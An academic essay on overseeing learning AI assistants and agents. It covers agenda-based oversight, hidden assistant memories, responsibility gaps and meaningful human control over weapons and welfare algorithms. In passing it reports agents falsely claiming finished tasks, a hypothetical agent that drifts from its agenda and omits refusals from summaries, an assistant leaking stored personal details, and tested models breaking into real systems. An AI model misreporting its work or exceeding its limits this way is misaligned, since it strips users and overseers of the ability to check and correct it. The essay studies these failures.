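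This answers part of what Kuilman and colleagues ask. The user sets the assistant's duties, within the limits her employer and the law impose. The assistant doesn't have to guess what an ideal version of her would want, because she reflects on that herself during inspection. But Baum and colleagues limit their account to a single user and leave agents that negotiate with each other for later work, so the problem of greedy assistants remains. Their proposal also doesn't make the gains more equal. Writing an agenda and reading records takes time and skill, and Baum and colleagues accept that a user without support will fail at this even with a well-designed system.

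### Four ways the agenda can fail

Baum and colleagues sort failures by where in the cycle they arise, which helps to show who could have prevented them.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The agenda is incomplete or unsuitable | She never mentions mentoring | The user |
| Translation | The system does not put the agenda into a form the agent can use | "Students come before publicity" becomes a fixed list of approved senders | The provider |
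| Compliance | The agent does not act on the agenda | It sends out a manuscript despite the ban | The provider |
| Inspection | Nobody checks the agent's record against the agenda | She skips the review, or the log is too long for anyone to read | The user in the first case, the provider in the second |

Compliance failures are reportedly the best documented. For example, in tests by Shapira and colleagues, agents reported finishing tasks that they had not finished. Such false reports also undermine inspection, because a user who relies on them will not find the fault.

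To prevent such failures, a system must be able to hold an agenda as reasons, keep records that the user can read, and apply her revisions promptly. Baum and colleagues think agents do not yet meet these demands in any substantial sense. They argue that if high-risk agents cannot meet them, people should postpone using those agents rather than settle for weaker oversight.

### When the assistant also learns

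In the example, the agenda changes when the group leader revises it. If the agent also learns from her behaviour, its interpretation of the agenda can change while the agenda stays the same.

Suppose her agenda allows the agent to refuse a student only when she has an urgent deadline. At first, the agent counts a deadline as urgent if it is no more than two days away. It treats her silence as approval and extends the limit by one day after each week without a complaint. After eight weeks, the limit is ten days. The leader of a research group nearly always has a deadline within ten days, so the agent can now refuse almost any student, even though she has not changed the agenda.

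Baum and colleagues would count this as a failure, because they require the agent to track the agenda throughout. They also suggest drift as one trigger for a call to the user. But the trigger would catch such slow drift only if it compared the agent with its original version, as the FDA's tests do. The group leader could keep, say, 50 old messages with the answers she wanted at the start, and run the updated agent on them every month. This check would still miss changes in how the agent handled messages unlike those 50.

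Her own judgement may change too. After a year of the agent keeping students away, she may have grown used to quiet mornings and rank mentoring lower. Baum and colleagues describe the cycle as a spiral because each round should refine the agenda, but here each round would adjust her commitments to fit the agent's behaviour.

The agent can also affect what she sees. If it writes the weekly summary and learns that she prefers short ones, it may leave out the refusals. Students who want to complain will probably email her, and the agent sorts her email.

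She could give students a way to reach her that bypasses the agent, and read a random sample of the original messages instead of relying on a summary. Before each revision, she could reread her first agenda and her reasons for every later change. These precautions would help her notice that she was changing her mind. They wouldn't prove that the first agenda was right, since she might have good reasons to spend less time on mentoring.

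### Whether this control is an illusion

An agenda, a log and a schedule of reviews could make it look as if someone is in control when nobody is. Baum and colleagues take this objection seriously, and accept that the whole procedure could become a ritual that satisfies regulators and changes nothing. They reply that three features of their proposal make such an illusion easier to recognise:

- An agenda that gives reasons differs visibly from a checklist written for compliance.
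- Inspection means reading patterns across many actions, which differs from merely keeping records.
- The user has to answer for harm whether or not she went through the procedure, so the paperwork does not protect her.

They do not claim that any of these prevents the illusion. Somebody must still make the effort to recognise it, and a busy user may be the least likely to do so.

The tracking condition suggests a more direct test. The group leader could give two copies of her agent the same 40 requests from students. One copy's agenda would rank students first, and the other's would rank them last. If both copies refuse exactly the same 12 requests, the ranking is having no effect. If the agent learns, she would need to repeat the test from time to time.

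### What users can see, edit and delete

Current assistants store memories about their users, mostly without being asked. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,050 memories from the accounts of 80 ChatGPT users. Only 84 of the memories, or 4 per cent, followed an explicit request to remember something. In a larger sample, *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found that ChatGPT had made 95 per cent of 7,051 memory updates without a command from the user. About half of the memories in the first study contained psychological information, such as a user's goals or fears. Most of the study's memories were accurate, in the sense that 84 per cent were based directly on what the user had said.

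The three largest American providers give users different kinds of access:

- *ChatGPT.* In June 2026 OpenAI began to introduce a memory that a background process continually rewrites. As OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains, a note that someone is going to Singapore in July can become a note that they went. Users can read and correct a summary, but OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that it may omit details. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to something less often without deleting the source.
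- *Claude.* Since August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude’s memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026), users have been able to see everything Claude remembers, topic by topic, and edit or delete it. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* adds that Claude leaves out sensitive subjects such as health unless the user opts in. The same memory serves Anthropic's Cowork agent when it runs in the cloud, so one correction affects both what Claude says and what it does.
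- *Gemini.* Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* tells users how to find, edit and delete information they have saved. To remove something Gemini has learned from a connected app, Google tells them to delete every chat that contains it.

Deleting a conversation often does not erase what an assistant remembers from it. Suppose the mail assistant's user had once told ChatGPT or Claude that she had no time to write references. If she deleted that chat, either product could still have a separate memory of her remark. To remove the information from ChatGPT, she would have to delete the saved memory, the original chat and any other source that contained it, such as a file or a connected email account.

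Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, tested whether such controls work. In June and July 2026 they gave five assistants invented users with 83 personal details, using unusual values so that an assistant could not guess them. They compared the details on the memory page with those they could extract by asking about each one. Then they deleted everything and asked again. The table gives their results for accounts that had never asked the assistant to remember anything.

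| Assistant | Details visible to the user | Details that specific questions revealed | Questions that still revealed a detail after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 71.1% | 26.7% |
| Copilot | 0% | 34.9% | 23.8% |
| Replika | 38.6% | 48.2% | 13.4% |
| Gemini | 0% | 30.1% | 0% |
| Claude | 25.3% | 25.3% | 0.6% |

On average, the memory pages showed 21 percentage points less than the questions revealed. After deletion, Gemini did well on direct questions but still disclosed some details when asked indirectly. The companies have since changed their products, so these figures may be out of date. They still show that a memory page can be a poor guide to what an assistant has stored.

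Hidden memories matter more when an assistant can act. In a demonstration by Jarin and colleagues, Gemini had access to email, and 31.9 per cent of attempts led it to send a stored personal detail to an outside recipient. The details included home addresses and health conditions, and none of them appeared in the conversation that led to the email. Users could hardly write a rule against sharing information they did not know the assistant had.

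Even a complete list of memories records only what the assistant has learned about its user, not what it may do with that knowledge or how much weight each item carries, so it is not a normative agenda. The group leader might read "prefers to keep mornings free" in the list and agree with it. She would need a record of refused meetings to discover that her students can only come in the mornings and that the agent has been turning them away.

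## Who is responsible for behaviour a system has learned

The group leader never told her agent to turn students away in the mornings, and the company that made the agent has never heard of her students. If a student fails a course for lack of supervision, both can say they neither chose this behaviour nor knew about it. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that such excuses can be valid when a machine learns, and that sometimes nobody can fairly be blamed.

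### The argument for a gap

With an ordinary machine, the operating manual settles who is responsible. It tells the operator what the machine will do, and so hands control over from the maker. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. People who burn their house down with a normal candle are responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible, because nobody expects candles to do that. Matthias thinks that a learning machine has no such manual, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

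1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it.
2. They have enough control only if they can know, and if necessary change, the rules by which it acts.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules in use, so neither its maker nor its operator can know them.
4. Therefore nobody is responsible for what it does as a result of learning.

In one example, a lift system that learns traffic patterns strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The system learns by trial and error, so its makers have to allow some errors. In another example, a robot dog learns that galloping saves battery power, and runs into a small child.

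The first premise is plausible for blame but not for everything people call responsibility. If a dog digs up the neighbour's garden while its owner is at work, the owner could not have stopped it but still owes the neighbour an apology and perhaps replacement plants. Matthias mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, which makes the gap look wider than it is.

The second premise is too strong. Managers control their staff without being able to read the rules in their heads. In reply to a similar point, Matthias argues that statistics don't help, because knowing that 97 per cent of lifts run within 1 per cent of their best performance guarantees nothing about a particular lift. But a maker who knows that the system will occasionally strand someone can add a fixed rule that nobody waits more than five minutes, without knowing what the system has learned. Matthias also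 concedes in a footnote that the maker may be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning.

When a machine changes its own rules, it follows a procedure that people chose. Kellmeyer, Cochrane and colleagues (2016), in *The Effects of Closed-Loop Medical Devices on the Autonomy and Accountability*, discuss brain implants that detect epileptic seizures and learn how to interrupt them. They note that one could hold the engineer accountable however independent the implant becomes, because the engineer decided how much control to give it.

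The premise also fits some systems better than others. Matthias accepts that people can inspect and correct programs that store their knowledge as explicit rules. His worry begins with neural networks, whose knowledge nobody can read directly. A mail assistant that keeps its profile of the user as a readable list falls between the two, because a neural network still interprets the list.

Somebody may still be responsible even if no single person has enough control. Kropp and Renner (2026), in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, hold that responsibility arises in a whole network of people and machines and cannot be assigned to separate actors. They describe a boy who compulsively washes his hands and may be given a wristband that signals when his stress rises. His therapists would depend on his parents, on technicians, and on sensor readings that they only partly understand.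 This is a realistic example of how several reasonable choices can together cause harm. But if a false reading hurts the boy, somebody has to explain it to his parents and somebody has to repair the wristband, and saying that the network is responsible would not help.

Matthias regards the responsibility gap as a dilemma because he believes society cannot do without learning machines. This is more convincing for software that looks for lung cancer where there is no pathologist than for software that sorts mail, whose maker can hardly claim that society needs it.

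### Four gaps and a gap in control

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, divide the problem according to what people may want when they look for someone responsible:

- *Culpability*: nobody deserves blame for a harm. For example, a self-driving car that learns from many drivers' data causes an avoidable crash that no engineer, driver or regulator could have predicted alone.
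- *Moral accountability*: people cannot explain their own actions to others. A doctor who relied on diagnostic software cannot tell her patient the reasons for the diagnosis.
- *Public accountability*: a public body cannot explain its decisions to citizens. Some American states allocated welfare benefits with software from private contractors, who could not or would not account for its mistakes.
- *Active responsibility*: people do not recognise a duty to prevent harm, or lack the skill or motivation to fulfil it. A technology manager may sincerely believe that her products benefit everyone and that their effects on privacy are not her job.

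Matthias's argument concerns only the culpability gap, and a remedy for one gap may leave the others open. A compensation fund can pay a crash victim without explaining the crash, and an investigation can explain it a year later without showing that anyone could have prevented it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that such gaps existed before learning machines. In any large organisation, many people may each contribute a little to a harm that none of them intended. Machine learning worsens this problem by making the outcome harder to predict and explain.

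Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp deny that there is a gap in blame. They argue that either everyone took reasonable care, in which case the harm is an accident that calls for no blame, or somebody accepted too great a risk in designing, selling or permitting the machine and is indirectly to blame. They worry instead about a *control gap*, in which the machine's control over its own behaviour falls short of what would keep the risk acceptable.

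On this view, the lift system has a control gap as soon as it can strand people, even if nobody has yet missed a meeting. This has the practical advantage that engineers can look for control gaps before any harm occurs. But the proposal deals only with culpability. However safe the doctor's software is, she still cannot explain the diagnosis. Someone must also decide how much risk is acceptable, and for whom.

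### When the user did the teaching

As programmers lose influence over a learning machine, its surroundings, including its users, gain influence. This alone does not make users responsible for what the machine learns, because they can influence it without controlling it. A father who teaches his son to swear bears a different responsibility from one whose son overhears him swearing on the phone, and users of adaptive systems are usually more like the second father. To be responsible as a teacher is, a user would at least have to know that the system was learning from her, have some idea of what it was learning, and be able to correct it.

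Suppose that a university supplies the mail assistant to a member of its staff. She deletes most messages from private addresses that she does not recognise, because nearly all of them are advertising. The assistant hides a category of mail once its user has deleted at least 95 per cent of 60 such messages unread. She deletes 57 of the first 60 unread, exactly 95 per cent, so it hides the ones that follow. The three she opened all came from former students, who lose their university addresses when they graduate. A month later, another former student writes from a private address to ask for a reference by Friday. She never sees the message, and without the reference he does not get the job.

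| | What they knew | What they could alter | What they gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | That she was deleting advertising, but not that this taught the assistant to hide mail | Her habits and settings | About ten minutes a day |
| Developer | That the rule could hide one wanted message in 20 | The rule, and whether the assistant asks before it hides anything | Sales |
| University | That graduates write from private addresses to ask for references | The choice of product, and a weekly list of hidden mail, which it had switched off because staff found it annoying | Staff time |

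The user did more than anyone else to cause the behaviour, but she understood it least. She would bear more of the blame if she had received the weekly list and ignored it. She did not know the list existed, so she had no reason to look for it.

The developer had never heard of this student, but it could foresee the kind of harm he suffered, because any rule that hides a category at 95 per cent will lose some mail that people want. The three messages she opened were the best evidence of what she cared about, and the rule disregarded them. If the assistant had asked her once before hiding anything, it would probably have prevented the harm.

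The university knew that graduates have only private addresses, the one fact that made the rule dangerous here. It also removed the list that would have let its staff notice. Removing the list is the easiest decision in the case to criticise, although the person who made it was probably just responding to complaints.

Nobody, then, had all the knowledge needed to predict the harm, and the case fails the tracing condition, which requires one person who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it. That does not excuse everybody, because the developer could have asked its customers who writes to their staff from private addresses, and the university could have asked what the rule would do to such mail. Both had more opportunity than the user to combine this knowledge, so it seems fair to blame them more than her.

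### Why cause and knowledge do not settle it

Kuilman argues that facts about who caused a harm and what they knew are not enough to determine whom to trace it to. Too many people help to cause what a system does, often years before it does it. No one can foresee every outcome of a design either, so we have to ask what the designers *should* have known, which depends on what people in their position owe to others.

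A system can also control the evidence its user would judge it by. Someone who relies on a search program sees only the documents it returns. Kuilman compares this with an imagined brain chip that alters how much evidence its wearer needs before acting. The search program is less drastic because its user can still look elsewhere. But she has little reason to do so if past results have led her to trust it, and it then seems harsh to say she should have known better.

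Another approach relies on Fischer and Ravizza's idea that people become responsible partly by taking responsibility, as children learn to do. Kuilman objects that designers who never felt responsible for their product would then escape responsibility. A product could also train its users to feel responsible for faults that are not theirs. Something like this may have happened to the drivers in the steering-wheel experiment.

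Kuilman therefore proposes *normative* tracing conditions, based on the work of the political philosopher Iris Marion Young. People's responsibility for an outcome, even one that others brought about, depends on:

- how much influence they have over the social processes that led to it
- how much they stand to gain from it
- how far they can change the reasons and abilities of the people who acted

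There is an exception when those people deliberately misuse the system, but a company that lets the misuse continue becomes responsible through negligence.

Under these conditions, the developer in the mail case is the most responsible, since it wrote the rule, profits from every copy and could change them all. The university comes next. The user comes last, because she gained only a few minutes and influenced only her own copy. This holds even though nobody foresaw the harm, and assigning responsibility this way gives those who profit from a system a reason to look for problems early.

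They work less well as a test of blame. Young asked such questions to find out who should help correct an unjust social structure, which she distinguished from who is guilty. A company can profit from a product that causes an accident no reasonable precaution would have prevented, but the profit does not show that the company did anything wrong. Kuilman also leaves open whether "gain" means only money or includes social standing and influence over public debate.

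Kuilman's main example illustrates the difficulty. In 2024 French authorities began a case against Pavel Durov, who created the messaging app Telegram, for facilitating crimes by its users. Durov objected that nobody would innovate under such a threat. Kuilman replies that Durov gains from the app and could have changed the large anonymous groups that invite criminal use. But people who plan crimes on Telegram are deliberately misusing it, so the exception applies unless Durov let the misuse continue. Establishing that requires finding out what he knew and when he knew it.

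It seems best to use norms about roles to decide who must monitor and repair a system, but to consider what people knew before blaming them. The norms still affect blame indirectly, because they determine what each person should have found out.

### A duty to answer without fault

The student who lost the job may not care much about degrees of blame. He wants to know why nobody replied. Baum and colleagues argue that somebody owes him an answer even if nobody was at fault. They call this *strict moral answerability*, and take the idea from one of the paper's authors, Maximilian Kiener. It has three features:

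- It is a duty to give reasons, and blame follows only if the reasons are inadequate.
- It is owed to particular people, namely those whose interests the answerable person's role required her to protect.
- It is strict in the lawyer's sense, so it does not depend on intention, recklessness or negligence.

Suppose a group leader has written instructions for her Secretary Agent and reviews its work regularly, but it still exposes a confidential draft in a way that nothing in its record had suggested. The philosopher David Shoemaker would say that she is not answerable for this. On his account, people are answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did, and nobody can respond to a danger they cannot foresee.

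Kiener replies that although the leader had no chance to stop this particular leak, she had an earlier chance to take precautions against leaks in general. Taking precautions is a way of responding to the reasons against a harm. Since she had that chance, she must answer for the leak.

A person asked to answer for what her agent did may *justify* it by showing that nothing was wrong with it, or *excuse* it by admitting a fault in her instructions that she could not reasonably have discovered. She may also deny that the agent caused the harm, or show that preventing it was not part of her role. If none of these applies, she can acknowledge the failure and apologise. The people affected can demand an answer even if she cannot reconstruct what the agent took into account.

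Several people can be answerable for the same harm. If the agent's software failed to follow her instructions, Baum and colleagues hold that she and the provider may each be fully answerable, because responsibility is not a fixed quantity to be divided between them. There would then be too many answerable people rather than too few, which they consider a more manageable problem. Who should pay compensation is a separate question that they do not try to settle.

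An objection comes from *moral luck*, the way people's moral standing seems to depend on things outside their control. Two group leaders might write identical instructions and review their agents equally carefully. If one agent leaks a confidential draft and the other happens never to receive one, only the first leader has to face an angry colleague.

Baum and colleagues accept that their account redistributes luck but does not remove it. It is a matter of luck whether a leader's instructions anticipated the cases that arose. But they argue that she is answerable for whatever falls within her role, however things turn out, and that luck affects only whether she has a justification, has an excuse or is open to blame. They add that anyone who takes on a role accepts some luck with it.

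This is a good reply if having to answer is only a minor burden. In practice, it can take months and damage a career, and the unlucky leader has to bear this while her equally careful colleague does not. The reply would be stronger if the people demanding answers took care not to treat the demand as an accusation.

A more serious difficulty arises when a system learns from behaviour that its user did not intend as instruction. The group leader set her agent's terms, so she clearly had an earlier chance to take precautions. The mail assistant's user only deleted advertising. If she had no warning that this would lead the assistant to hide mail, she had hardly any chance to prevent it, and the argument for holding her answerable for the assistant's behaviour is weak. She may still be answerable to the student because she had promised to write references and could have given her students a more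 reliable way to reach her.

The developer could make the user answerable by having the assistant ask her before it hides any mail. The assistant could tell her that it was about to stop showing mail from unfamiliar private addresses, show her the three messages she had opened, and let her refuse. But if it showed her forty such notices a week, she would approve them all without reading them, and the developer would have an excuse without having given her any control.

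### Blame that falls on the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a human operator who takes the blame when a complex system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the operator absorbs blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its maker. Operators are easy to blame because people can see what they did or failed to do, whereas designers made their decisions long before and out of sight.

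Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which an Uber test car in automated mode hit and killed a pedestrian after its sensing system failed. Prosecutors later charged the human operator on board, who could have braked. But Uber had chosen to test features on public roads before they were safe, and the state's authorities had allowed it because they wanted to attract technology companies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci conclude that Uber and the authorities also bear some moral culpability for the death, and owe the victim's relatives and the public an explanation.

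Watching the road was the operator's job, and an operator who neglects it can still be at fault, even if the company is more so. Elish warns against ending the inquiry with the operator. Blaming the nearest person is fair only if that person had the training, information and time to prevent the harm, and people are poor at watching a machine that rarely fails.

Learning makes such misplaced blame more likely, because the log of what the system learned records its user's actions. If the student complained, the developer could truthfully show that the user had deleted 57 messages of this kind. The log would not include the developer's choice of 95 per cent or the university's decision to switch off the weekly list. A fair investigation would need records of those decisions too.

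### Whether some gaps are acceptable

Searching for someone to blame can do harm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci credit John Danaher with observing that people who find no proper target for their anger may look for a scapegoat. One way to avoid this is to accept that some harms have no culprit. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also discuss the view of Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who point out that bridges sometimes collapse even though everybody took reasonable precautions. Society tolerates this, and Simpson and Müller think it can tolerate similar accidents with learning machines if the risk is as low as technology allows and no individual bears an unfair share of it.

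Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. In a tragic decision, every option sacrifices something important, and the person who decides may carry the guilt for life. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients who both need it faces such a decision. If a machine chose between them, nobody would have to bear that guilt, and Danaher counts this as a benefit to weigh against the loss of human responsibility.

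The benefit is real but may be smaller than it looks. Somebody still has to decide whether to use the machine and which factors it should use, so some of the guilt may just move to a hospital committee. Doctors who no longer make such choices may also find it harder to explain them to a patient's family, which would leave a gap in moral accountability.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in culpability are unavoidable and acceptable, but object that Simpson and Müller do not provide a fair way to decide which ones. People know roughly what reasonable care means for a bridge, but they disagree about what it means for systems that change under the influence of makers and users. If engineers set the standard, they would be judging their own work, and the public might reasonably expect more of them.

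The mail case might have been such an acceptable accident if the developer had tested the rule, the assistant had asked before hiding anything, the weekly list had gone out, and the student's message had still disappeared through a fault nobody could have expected. Blaming no one would then be reasonable. The student would still deserve an explanation, and someone would still have to change the rule, because otherwise the assistant would hide the next student's request for a reference.

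## Whether meaningful human control over autonomous systems can be achieved

Blaming the developer or the university for the student's lost message makes sense only if they could have controlled what the mail assistant did. Critics have argued on several grounds that nobody can control such systems, or that nobody does. Their arguments support three different claims:

- Control is *impossible*, because no combination of people, rules and machines could provide it.
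- Control is *too costly*, because people can have it only by giving up most of what makes the system useful.
- Control is *seldom achieved*, although people could have it at a reasonable price.

These claims call for different responses. If nobody can control a certain kind of weapon, a rule that requires control amounts to a ban on that weapon. If control costs too much, an army or a hospital must decide whether to pay for it, accept less of it or do without the system. If people could have control but rarely do, they need better designs and better-run organisations, and perhaps should stop using the system until these are in place.

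### Whether autonomy excludes control

In 1984 the philosopher Daniel Dennett defined control in roughly this way: A controls B if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants it to be in. *What does "Meaningful Human Control" mean?*, a discussion card for project teams in the British Ministry of Defence, quotes this definition and derives two requirements from it. The controller must want B to be in some state, and must be able to bring that state about. Someone flying a model aeroplane by radio controls it if it climbs, turns and lands when they want it to. They still control it even though they cannot make it swim, because swimming is not one of its normal states.

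The definition seems to rule out control over anything autonomous:

1. A person controls a machine only if the person can put it into whichever of its normal states they want.
2. An autonomous machine enters some of its states without human input.
3. While it does so, nobody can put it into a different state.
4. Therefore nobody controls an autonomous machine, at least in the respects in which it is autonomous.

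The conclusion follows only if people must exercise control at the moment the machine acts, and Dennett's definition does not require that. If a woman sets a timer at midnight to warm her house by seven, she puts the heating into the state she wants by delegating the task to the timer, even though she is asleep when the heating comes on.

Di Nucci's control paradox is the worry that people who hand over a task to get better results may lose control of it. He thinks a better understanding of delegation could resolve it, and compares delegating to machines with representative government. Voters hand decisions to politicians to be better governed, and may then feel powerless. On this comparison, though, they have lost control only if they cannot set limits on the politicians, find out what they do or remove them.

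Delegation also requires knowledge. In the discussion card's example, an unmarked dial that turns a device left or right without showing how far provides only "bare control". Someone who does not know that a device has an off switch is not in control of it either, even if a colleague who knows would be.

In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, Wood (2026) applies the idea of delegation to weapons that nobody can guide or stop after launch. One example is an anti-tank weapon that recognises targets by radar, engine noise and vibrations in the ground. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. The officer who deploys it can prevent most mistakes beforehand. She can choose a model with a range of five miles so that it will not attack a city fifty miles away. She can keep it away from farms and building sites, or send it out at night, when farmers are at home but tanks are still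 deployed. She can also require all its sensors to agree before it fires, and switch off the vibration sensor where soft ground would make it useless.

Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the *policy loop*, in which people define the rules a weapon will follow, and the *firing loop*, in which the weapon carries them out. On this view, people can control a weapon from the policy loop alone. Control depends on whether the system is *will-extending*, carrying out a decision a person has really made, or *will-offloading*, leading the person to stop deciding.

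Software that only recommends targets can be worse by this test than a weapon that fires by itself. Suppose an officer approves every recommendation because the software has processed more information than she could. She is in the loop each time but no longer makes the decisions. Wood adds that hearing the machine's recommendation is likely to influence any thinking the officer does afterwards.

Wood's standard for control is low. It implies that a man who fires a gun blindly into the air has meaningful control over the gun and is using it with criminal negligence. An officer who knows that her weapon may hit a bulldozer controls the weapon, though not the outcome. The low standard keeps it clear who is responsible, as the tracing condition requires, but gives up most of the tracking condition. Wood does this deliberately and defends the choice with the example of a thermostat that learns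 how warm its owner feels. When the owner wears a thick sweater, the thermostat cools the office, even when the cold could make a visiting colleague ill. Wood thinks the owner still controls the thermostat and has merely forgotten an obligation.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could reply that one should test the owner and the thermostat together. The two together respond to the colleague's needs if the owner can turn up the heating when they remember the visit, but respond less well if the owner can change the setting only early in the morning, as in one version of Wood's example. The disagreement is then partly about how responsive a system must be to count as under control.

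Wood excludes systems that go on learning in the field, because the argument assumes that people have ultimate control over the program. The thermostat also learns, which is in tension with this exclusion, but it learns only how to reach the 72°F its owner chose. If it could also learn a new target, the owner would no longer have set the terms of the delegation. The same is true of an anti-tank weapon that learned to count lorries as tanks.

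In Dennett's terms, learning can add new states to a machine's normal range. The mail assistant's user could choose whether to send, rewrite or delete a draft. But once the assistant had learned to hide mail, she could neither choose nor forbid this, because she did not know about it.

The argument from autonomy therefore shows only that nobody can control each act of a machine that acts alone. This doesn't rule out controlling the machine through limits set in advance. The argument is much stronger against a machine that can change those limits by learning.

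### Too fast, too many and too opaque to judge

A person may have every formal power over a system and still be unable to judge what it does. The political theorist Elke Schwarz has raised this worry about weapons that use AI. As an argument against control, it has four steps:

1. People have meaningful control over a use of force only if they judge whether it is right.
2. Judging takes time, a manageable number of cases and some grasp of the reasons in each.
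3. Weapons that use AI can work too fast, propose too many targets and rely on calculations that nobody can follow.
4. The people who approve the targets are then not judging them.

Schwarz also thinks that working with such systems changes their operators, leaving them less and less room to act as moral agents. Wood is much more favourable to autonomous weapons, but similarly describes officers who defer to targeting software as cogs in a machine.

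Suppose software proposes 120 targets a day to an officer who works ten hours, which gives her five minutes for each. If judging a target properly takes half an hour, she can judge only 20, and must either approve the other 100 unexamined or drop them. Six officers could judge all 120. Speed and scale often make control expensive rather than impossible, and an army that employs one officer where it needs six has chosen not to pay for the staff that control requires.

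More officers would not help if nobody can find out why the software chose a target. The architect Eyal Weizman lost permission to enter the United States without a visa after an algorithm flagged him as a security threat. The official did not know why, and told him that finding out would require fifteen years of his travel history. With more time, the official could have reread the algorithm's result but could not have judged whether it was right. Testers can learn something about an opaque system by changing its inputs and watching what happens, as with the wolves and huskies, but only about the kinds of cases they think to test.

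The best reply is that people can often make the judgement earlier. The crews of automatic missile defences, for instance, can decide beforehand that almost anything flying at them at that speed is an attack. This works because few reasons are relevant and they seldom change. It works much less well for deciding whether a man running out of a building is a fighter, a civilian or someone trying to surrender, because that depends on details nobody can list in advance. In such cases an army may have to choose between slower weapons and less control.

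Judging in advance also depends on getting the facts right. In September 2026, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* described security tests in which its models had broken into real computer systems. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

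This was a failure to track the facts, because a model that treats a real company's network like a simulated one is not responding to a morally relevant difference. The testers had also relied on a barrier that did not exist. Someone who delegates a task by setting limits needs to check that the limits hold, and a system that acts quickly leaves little time to discover that they don't.

Learning from users strengthens the argument from scale. Suppose a company has a million users and each user's copy of an assistant learns separately. Inspecting every copy for one hour would take 500 people a year, and the first copies would have changed long before the last inspection. The company could instead inspect a sample and forbid certain kinds of change in every copy. These measures would give the company some control at a cost it could afford, but they would miss faults that occur in only a few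 copies.

### Oversight that people cannot perform

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee the algorithms governments use. Green argues that people cannot reliably provide this oversight, partly because of automation bias. Green also argues that the policies can do harm by making faulty or controversial software look acceptable, since an official will supposedly catch its mistakes. If both claims are true, requiring oversight does more to shield the software from objections than to protect the public.

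Oversight could even make decisions worse. Suppose a welfare office tests its caseworkers on 1,000 decisions by its software, 50 of which are wrong. The caseworkers correct 20 of the wrong decisions but also overturn 60 of the 950 right ones. If these were real cases, 90 claimants would get a wrong decision instead of 50. A rule that only required someone to review every case would not reveal the problem, because the caseworkers did so.

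Green proposes placing more of the burden on institutions. Before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify using one for that task and give evidence that the planned oversight works. The public should then be able to review and reject this justification. The welfare office in the example would have to change its plans, because its own test shows that its caseworkers do more harm than good.

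Later work has tried to specify what makes an overseer effective. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, list four requirements:

- enough causal power over the system and its effects
- suitable access to knowledge about the situation
- control over one's own behaviour
- intentions that fit the role

A caseworker may have the power to overturn a decision but not be shown the reasons for it. She may be too tired to concentrate, or have a daily quota that rewards her for approving everything. The office could correct these problems by showing her the evidence, shortening her shifts and abolishing the quota.

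Green's argument therefore supports the claim that people seldom achieve control. It would support a stronger claim only if oversight kept failing after institutions had removed the obstacles. But institutional control also has weaknesses, because an agency that has already bought the software has a motive to find that its oversight works, and public review helps only if outsiders have the time and expertise to check the evidence.

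The problem gets worse when the software learns from caseworkers' corrections. Suppose the software makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, and better-supported caseworkers catch 40 of them. The software learns to stop making those 40 mistakes, but it still makes the other 10, which are of kinds the caseworkers do not notice. It is now much more accurate, but the caseworkers catch none of its remaining mistakes, and 10 claimants still get a wrong decision. If the office relies on the earlier test, it will believe that its staff still catch 80 per cent of mistakes.

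### A phrase with too many meanings

Some critics argue that the phrase "meaningful human control" cannot guide designers, who need to be able to tell whether a design meets a standard. They say the phrase allows conflicting answers about the same design.

The first difficulty is that the word *meaningful* is ambiguous. If it describes the human, it excludes people without the right abilities or training, such as someone with no medical knowledge who checks software that reads X-rays. If it describes the control, it excludes a driver who has one second to take over from a car, since drivers need about 8 to 15 seconds on average to grasp the situation around them. It might also refer to what is meaningful in life, such as judgements about what is good or beautiful. Film studio executives may keep the power to reject any script that software recommends, yet let its hidden criteria settle what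 counts as a good film.

The words *human* and *control* are no clearer than *meaningful*. The *human* could be the designer, the operator, the person affected or a government. *Control* could extend to the training data, the inputs, the outputs or the decision to use the system at all.

People can resolve these ambiguities by stating who controls what, when and by what means. For instance, the mail assistant's user controls each reply by editing or deleting it before it goes out. The developer controls how quickly the assistant learns, by setting the size of each adjustment. Both claims are clear enough to test. Courts have similarly made the vague phrase "reasonable care" more definite case by case.

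The objection explains why people find it hard to settle whether control is impossible, too costly or rare, since each person may have a different kind of control in mind. It does not show that any of these claims is true. Learning adds to the confusion because a company could truthfully advertise that its users approve every message, even though they have no say in how the assistant changes.

### What states mean by human control over weapons

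Weapons are a good test of whether a vague phrase can become a usable standard, because governments have argued over the wording for more than a decade. The US Department of Defense requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". As Wood reports, its directive also says that trained operators must readily understand the weapon, see its status and have clear procedures for switching it on and off. These requirements are useful, but the directive does not specify how much judgement is "appropriate", and that judgement may come well before the weapon fires.

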